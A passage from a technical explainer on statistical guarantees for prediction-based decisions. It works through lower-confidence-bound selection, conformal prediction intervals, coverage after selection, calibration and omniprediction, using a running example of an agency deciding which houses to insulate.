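The outer inequalities hold because each true average is within the stated width of its prediction, and the middle one holds because b has the highest lower bound. Regret is therefore at most 2w(a*), however poor the other predictions are, as long as their widths cover their errors. If the agency picked the highest prediction instead, the bound would be w(a*) + w(b), and this rule favours measures with large widths.

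Suppose 400 houses with roof insulation saved 0.45 on average, and four houses with a new wall coating saved 0.60. Hoeffding's inequality, with the 5 percent chance of failure divided among 20 measures and two directions, gives widths of 0.09 and 0.91. The lower bounds are 0.36 for the insulation and 0 for the coating, since savings can't be negative, so the agency prefers the insulation. Whenever roof insulation is the best of the 20 measures, choosing the measure with the highest lower bound loses at most 0.18.

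The rule does badly when the best option has few records. If the coating really saves 0.80, the agency loses 0.35 on every house and, as with the solid walls, never finds out. Many bandit algorithms therefore choose the highest *upper* bound instead, but that works only if new records can correct an overestimate.

More options also weaken the guarantee. With 400 records for each option, going from 20 options to 20,000 widens the intervals from 0.09 to 0.13, which is tolerable. But the number of records rarely grows with the number of options. If the same 8,000 records cover 2,000 options instead of 20, each option has four records and the width is 1.19, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

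Guarantees are harder to give when a model makes a separate prediction for each house, because almost every new house is an input missing from the records. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee intervals for f* that shrink as data accumulate without assumptions about the distribution. The true average could have a sharp spike at one input, and a finite sample would almost certainly miss it.

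Bertsimas and McCord (2018), in *Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data*, therefore assume that the average cost changes at most L times as fast as the distance between cases or decisions. Nearby records can then stand in for missing ones. One version of their method fits a regression tree, which sorts the records into groups with similar houses and similar decisions and predicts the average cost in each group. For a house x, the agency picks the decision z with the lowest value of

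μ̂(x, z) + λ₁√V(x, z) + λ₂B(x, z),

where μ̂ is the predicted cost, V is the variance of that prediction, and B is the average distance between the house and decision in question and the records in their group. Adding penalties to a cost has the same effect as subtracting a width from a saving. With suitable values of λ₁ and λ₂, regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(2/m) ln(2K/δ) + 4√( V(x, z*) ln(2K/δ) ) + 2L·B(x, z*).

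Here z* is the best decision and m is the smallest number of records in any group. As with 20 measures, uncertainty about worse decisions does not appear.

K grows with the decision space, and ln K is roughly proportional to the number of quantities the agency has to set at once. Suppose the tree has five groups of 400 houses, the noise variance is 0.01, and L and the largest distance are both 1. At δ = 0.05, the terms without B add up to 0.15 if the agency sets only insulation thickness, and to 0.41 if it sets five quantities. B also tends to increase, because records lie further apart in more dimensions.

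The bound also requires that past decisions depended only on recorded facts, so it would not hold for the judge who talks to defendants before releasing them. And the tree must form its groups without using the outcomes it later averages.

Penalising uncertainty can help even when every option has the same number of records. In an example by Bertsimas and McCord, one action has a fixed cost and m others have noisy costs with a standard deviation of 1. Either the fixed cost is 1 and the noisy costs have mean 0, or the fixed cost is 0 and the noisy costs have mean 1. The records contain m trials of each action. Suppose m is 10 and the fixed action is the better choice, with a cost of 0. At least one of the ten noisy actions has a sample average below 0 about 0.8 percent of the time, and choosing the lowest average then raises the expected cost by 1. With the smallest penalty their result allows,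 this mistake happens about once in two million times.

### Prediction intervals

A household that borrows to pay for insulation cares about its own saving, not the average for houses like it. *Conformal prediction* gives intervals for individual outcomes and works with any model. In the split version, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, the agency fits the model on some houses and uses others to set the width. With its 2,000 held-out houses and a target of 90 percent, it proceeds as follows:

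1. Compute the absolute error |y − f(x)| for each of the 2,000 houses.
2. Sort the errors and take the one in position 0.9 × 2,001, rounded up, which is the 1,801st smallest.
3. For a new house, report f(x) plus or minus that error.

If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 1,801st smallest is about 0.164. A house with a prediction of 0.50 then gets the interval from 0.336 to 0.664.

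If all the houses come from the same distribution, the new house's saving lies in its interval with probability at least 90 percent, whatever the model and whatever that distribution is. The new house's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 2,001 errors (its own and the 2,000 old ones), so it is one of the 1,801 smallest with probability 1,801/2,001, which is just over 90 percent.

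A prediction interval requires far fewer houses than a bound on average error. With only 19 held-out houses, the largest of their errors gives an interval with 95 percent coverage. But that 95 percent is an average over both held-out samples and new houses, and about one in seven samples of 19 houses gives an interval that covers fewer than 90 percent of new houses. The intervals also have to cover the noise, so more data do not shrink their width to zero.

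Coverage is also an average over types of house. If intervals cover 95 percent of cavity-walled houses and 45 percent of solid-walled ones, and one house in ten has solid walls, overall coverage is 90 percent. Guaranteeing 90 percent coverage at every input would be better, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that does so without assumptions must include each conceivable outcome with probability at least 90 percent at every input. The agency's intervals would then cover at least nine tenths of its scale on average, even for an excellent model, which would make them useless.

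The agency can achieve a weaker version by defining groups in advance, such as wall types, and computing a separate width for each from that group's errors. Every group then has 90 percent coverage, but the interval for a group with fewer than nine held-out houses spans the whole scale.

### Coverage among the selected cases

Coverage within groups defined in advance doesn't ensure coverage among the houses the agency's rule selects. In the earlier Bayesian correction example, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, and a house with a score of 0.60 has an expected saving of only 0.54. Intervals with 90 percent coverage across all houses extend 0.082 on either side of the prediction. This house's interval therefore runs from 0.518 to 0.682, and it covers the true saving only 69 percent of the time. When it misses, the true saving is nearly always below the interval.

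If the agency selects a share q of all houses, the miss rate among them can be up to 1/q times the overall rate, by the density-ratio inequality. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an example from an analysis of drug-discovery data, where over 30 percent of the seemingly promising prediction sets missed the outcome, although the nominal miss rate was 1 percent.

Jin and Ren restore coverage by changing which held-out cases they use to set the interval's width. For each selected house, they keep only the held-out houses that the agency would also have selected in that house's place on the waiting list. If the agency selects the top 5 percent by a fixed score, about 100 held-out houses remain, and the 91st smallest of their errors gives 90 percent coverage among the selected houses. The method also works for more complicated rules, such as choosing the best set of cases within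 a budget. In experiments with drug candidates and intensive-care stays, ordinary intervals covered too few selected cases under some rules and too many under others, while the adjusted intervals were close to their target coverage. But if the agency selects only the top 0.1 percent, too few held-out houses remain and the interval has to span the whole scale.

Some other methods limit the *false coverage rate*, the average share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value. That share counts as zero when the agency selects nothing, so this guarantee can be much weaker. If there is only one candidate and the agency selects it 10 percent of the time, a false coverage rate of 10 percent allows the interval to miss every time it is selected.

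Choosing a model or a coverage level after seeing the intervals also undermines the coverage guarantee. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) attributes the loss of coverage to selecting the model using the held-out cases but not the new one. Its corrected method repeats the selection for each possible outcome of the new case. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) warns that lowering the coverage level because the intervals look too wide invalidates the guarantee.

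### Acting on an interval

An interval alone does not determine a decision. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) conclude that intervals are good for decision-makers who want to limit the chance of a bad outcome. Such a person wants a decision and a stated payoff that the actual payoff will match or exceed with probability at least 90 percent. Among all such pairs, they want the highest stated payoff on average.

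Kiyani and colleagues proved that if a person knows only that the prediction sets have 90 percent coverage, no rule does better in the worst case, over all distributions consistent with that coverage, than choosing the action whose worst payoff over the set is highest. For a predicted saving of 0.50, the lowest saving in the interval is 0.336, so the worst payoff from insulating is 0.036 after the cost of 0.30, and the household should insulate. For a prediction of 0.45, the lowest saving is 0.286, which is less than the cost, so under this rule the household should not insulate, even though the expected gain is 0.15 if the prediction is right.

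Part of that loss comes from using a two-sided interval, which excludes high savings as well as low ones, although only low savings hurt the household. The agency could instead bound the saving only from below. With the same normal errors, this reduces the distance between the prediction and the lower bound from 0.164 to 0.128. A prediction of 0.45 then guarantees a saving of at least 0.322, so the household insulates.

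Kiyani and colleagues worked out the best sets in general and proved that such a person loses nothing by using prediction sets, provided the sets are designed for the decision. The best sets can have more than 90 percent coverage for some cases and less for others, depending on where coverage adds most to the stated payoff. A single number controls how the coverage is divided. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, starts from any model that predicts probabilities and uses held-out data to set that number. The 90 percent guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the stated payoffs are then low. In experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendations, the algorithm gave higher payoffs than earlier conformal methods at the same level of risk.

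The 90 percent is still an average over all cases, including those where the decision is to do nothing. A house left alone is certain to gain 0 and can't fall short, so all the failures are among the insulated houses. If the agency insulates one house in five, up to half of those could save less than promised. An agency that wants 90 percent of its insulated houses to save at least what was promised also has to adjust for selection.

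### Calibrated predictions

Someone who wants the highest average payoff needs a different property. A model is *calibrated* if, among the houses with the same prediction, the average saving equals that prediction:

E[ y | f(x) = v ] = v for every prediction v.

Insulating houses with a prediction of 0.45 therefore gains exactly 0.15 on average, and insulating those with a prediction of 0.25 loses 0.05. An agency that sees only the prediction can't do better than to insulate wherever it exceeds 0.30. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two resulting guarantees "no surprises", meaning that the average payoff is what the predictions implied, and "no regrets", meaning that no other way of using the predictions would have given a higher average payoff. The Bayesian correction, which replaces a score of 0.60 with 0.54, calibrates the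 model in this sense.

This works for payoffs that are linear in the outcome. A household that defaults when its saving falls below 0.10 can't rely on a calibrated average, but it could use a calibrated probability of falling below 0.10. Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025), in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints*, note that if the prediction is a probability distribution over outcomes, linearity requires only that people maximise their expected payoff.

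But the regret in "no regrets" compares the agency's decisions with those of the best *remapping* of the predictions, meaning the best rule that uses only f(x), whereas regret in the earlier sections compares them with the decisions f* would support. Suppose half of all houses truly save 0.70 and half save 0.10. A model that always predicts the overall average, here 0.40, is perfectly calibrated. With this model, the agency insulates every house and gains 0.10 on average. With f*, it would insulate only the better half and gain 0.20. Regret against f* is therefore 0.10, but regret against remappings is zero because there is only one prediction to remap.

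Excess error registers this difference. If g(v) is the average saving among houses with prediction v, then

E[(f − f*)²] = E[(f − g(f))²] + E[(g(f) − f*)²].

The term with f − g(f) is the calibration error, and the other term measures how much the target varies among inputs that receive the same prediction. For the constant prediction, the calibration error is 0 and the other term is 0.09. Calibration is therefore useful alongside a bound on test error but is a poor substitute for one.

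### Calibration for one decision

A single decision doesn't require full calibration. *Decision calibration* requires only that predictions are right on average among the cases that lead to the same action. With its threshold, the agency has only two groups to check, the houses it insulates and those it doesn't. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for real-valued outcomes. Let ε be the largest average error for any action, with cases that lead to other actions counted as zero. If payoffs change at most L times as fast as the outcome, then replacing each recommended action with another can gain at most 2Lε times the number of actions.

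For the agency's threshold, the limit is 2ε. Reversing the decision to insulate helps only if the insulated houses save less than predicted, and reversing the decision not to insulate helps only if the other houses would save more than predicted. Suppose the average error on the 2,000 held-out houses is zero in both groups, and the mean squared error is 0.010 as before. The empirical Bernstein bound then gives an ε of at most 0.017, so regret is at most 0.034, compared with 0.125 from squared error. The comparison is much weaker, though, because the only alternatives it covers are insulating every house, insulating none, and doing the opposite of what the model recommends.

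### Measuring calibration for every decision

A forecaster often doesn't know what people will use a prediction for. *Calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, covers all uses by measuring the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by remapping the predictions instead of taking them at face value. Most of the theory concerns probabilities of yes-or-no outcomes. The theory also applies to the agency's savings if payoffs are linear in the savings, because replacing a saving of 0.40 with a coin that lands heads 40 percent of the time leaves every expected payoff unchanged.

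An older measure, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), is the average distance between a prediction and the frequency of the outcome among cases with that prediction. Hu and Wu proved that calibration decision loss is between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. If a model always predicts 45 percent for events that happen 55 percent of the time, the ECE is 0.10. Someone who guesses yes or no, with a payoff of 1 for a right answer, loses 0.10 on average by relying on the model's predictions.

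No finite sample is enough to estimate calibration decision loss for every model. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, illustrate this with a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each prediction occurs only once in a sample, so some remapping turns every prediction into the outcome that followed. The loss computed from a sample of any size is at least 1/9, although the true loss is zero. Between November 2025 and May 2026, theorists published three ways around this problem.

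Gopalan and colleagues restrict the allowed remappings and let d be the VC dimension of the yes-or-no rules obtained by applying a threshold to each one. On the order of d/ε² cases, up to logarithms, are enough to test the loss to within ε, and any test needs at least on the order of √d. Nondecreasing remappings have d = 1, so testing takes few cases, but the test can miss errors that call for reversing the order of some predictions. Remappings with a slope of at most 1 have infinite d, because a function that wiggles slightly around 1/2 can cross it any number of times.

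*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, March 2026) limits regret by adding random noise to each prediction before anyone acts on it. The method relies on *smooth calibration error*, the largest average error when cases are weighted by a function that changes gradually with the prediction. This error is easy to estimate, but keeping it small doesn't limit regret by itself. For example, if an event happens half the time, and a model predicts 0.499 whenever it happens and 0.501 whenever it doesn't, the smooth calibration error is only about 0.0005. Yet anyone who acts only when the prediction is above 0.5 is wrong every time. With noise of up to 0.05, the two predictions become almost indistinguishable, and the same person is right about half the time. That is nearly the best anyone can do with the noisy predictions, so regret relative to their best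 use is small. If the smooth calibration error is s, noise of size √s limits this regret to order √s.

In May 2026, Bairaktari and colleagues kept every remapping in the comparison and asked people to round the predictions. Their measure randomly rounds each prediction up or down to a multiple of 1/m, keeping its average the same. It then computes roughly the calibration decision loss of the rounded predictions, and picks the power of two for m that best balances this loss against the rounding error 1/m. If the measure equals 0.01, a person who rounds predictions to multiples of 1/128 and takes them at face value has regret of at most 0.04 against every remapping.

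With T cases, the error in estimating this measure is of order 1/√T, up to logarithms, and no measure with such a guarantee can do better than 1/√T. The best earlier measures with the same protection had an error of order T^(−1/3). At 2,000 cases these rates are 0.022 and 0.079, but the logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, which is larger than the ratio between them, so the theorem alone doesn't show an advantage at that size. In experiments, the new measure had the smallest estimation variance in most settings. It also tracked regret when the best remapping was not monotone, while a measure restricted to monotone remappings did not.

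### One prediction for many users

*Omniprediction* asks for more than calibration because its comparison can include rules that use all the inputs. A model p is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class Q of competing models if, for every loss ℓ in the family and every q in Q,

E[ℓ(p(x), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(q(x), y)] + α.

The competitor can vary with the loss, but p must stay the same. If Q contains a rule that separates the houses that save 0.70 from those that save 0.10, the constant prediction of 0.40 is no longer an omnipredictor with a small α. A calibrated model is an omnipredictor with α = 0 only relative to remappings of its own predictions. Unlike training for one decision, omniprediction gives a single model that remains useful when the price of insulation changes from 0.30 to 0.50.

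For nondecreasing remappings, a simple procedure from 1955 called *Pool Adjacent Violators* is enough. It sorts cases by prediction, replaces each prediction with the average outcome at that prediction, and merges neighbours whose averages are out of order. Suppose four equally large groups have predictions of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and their average outcomes are 0.15, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.50. The middle two are out of order, so both get their average, 0.30. Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that, with enough data, the new predictions serve every user nearly as well as the nondecreasing remapping that is best for that user alone.

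Similar guarantees exist when cases arrive in sequence and follow no fixed distribution. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) reports that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a forecaster can keep every user's total regret against remappings to about √T over T rounds. Bechavod and colleagues allow users to have constraints as well as payoffs, and compare users' decisions with alternatives that change over time. Each user still only needs to solve the current problem as if the prediction were correct.

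### Matching the guarantee to the decision

The guarantees in the table are sufficient under the conditions described with each result. None of them is always necessary.

| Decision | Sufficient guarantee | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold or a few options, with every outcome on record | Small average squared error for each option | Regret against f* |
| Random choice among high-scoring options | Small average overestimation and a limit on the density ratio | Expected overestimation |
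| Best of many options, from fixed records | Valid bounds for all options at once | Regret, to twice the width at the best option |
| Sequence of decisions, with known rewards and transitions | Small error in estimated value in every state | Total loss over the sequence |
| Repeated choices where only the chosen outcome is seen | Exploration, with small error on the options actually tried | Total regret |
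| A choice that must rarely turn out badly | Prediction sets with high coverage, adjusted for selection if only some cases matter | Chance of falling below a stated payoff |
| Many users of one forecast | Calibration, or omniprediction for a stronger comparison | Regret against remappings or a chosen class |
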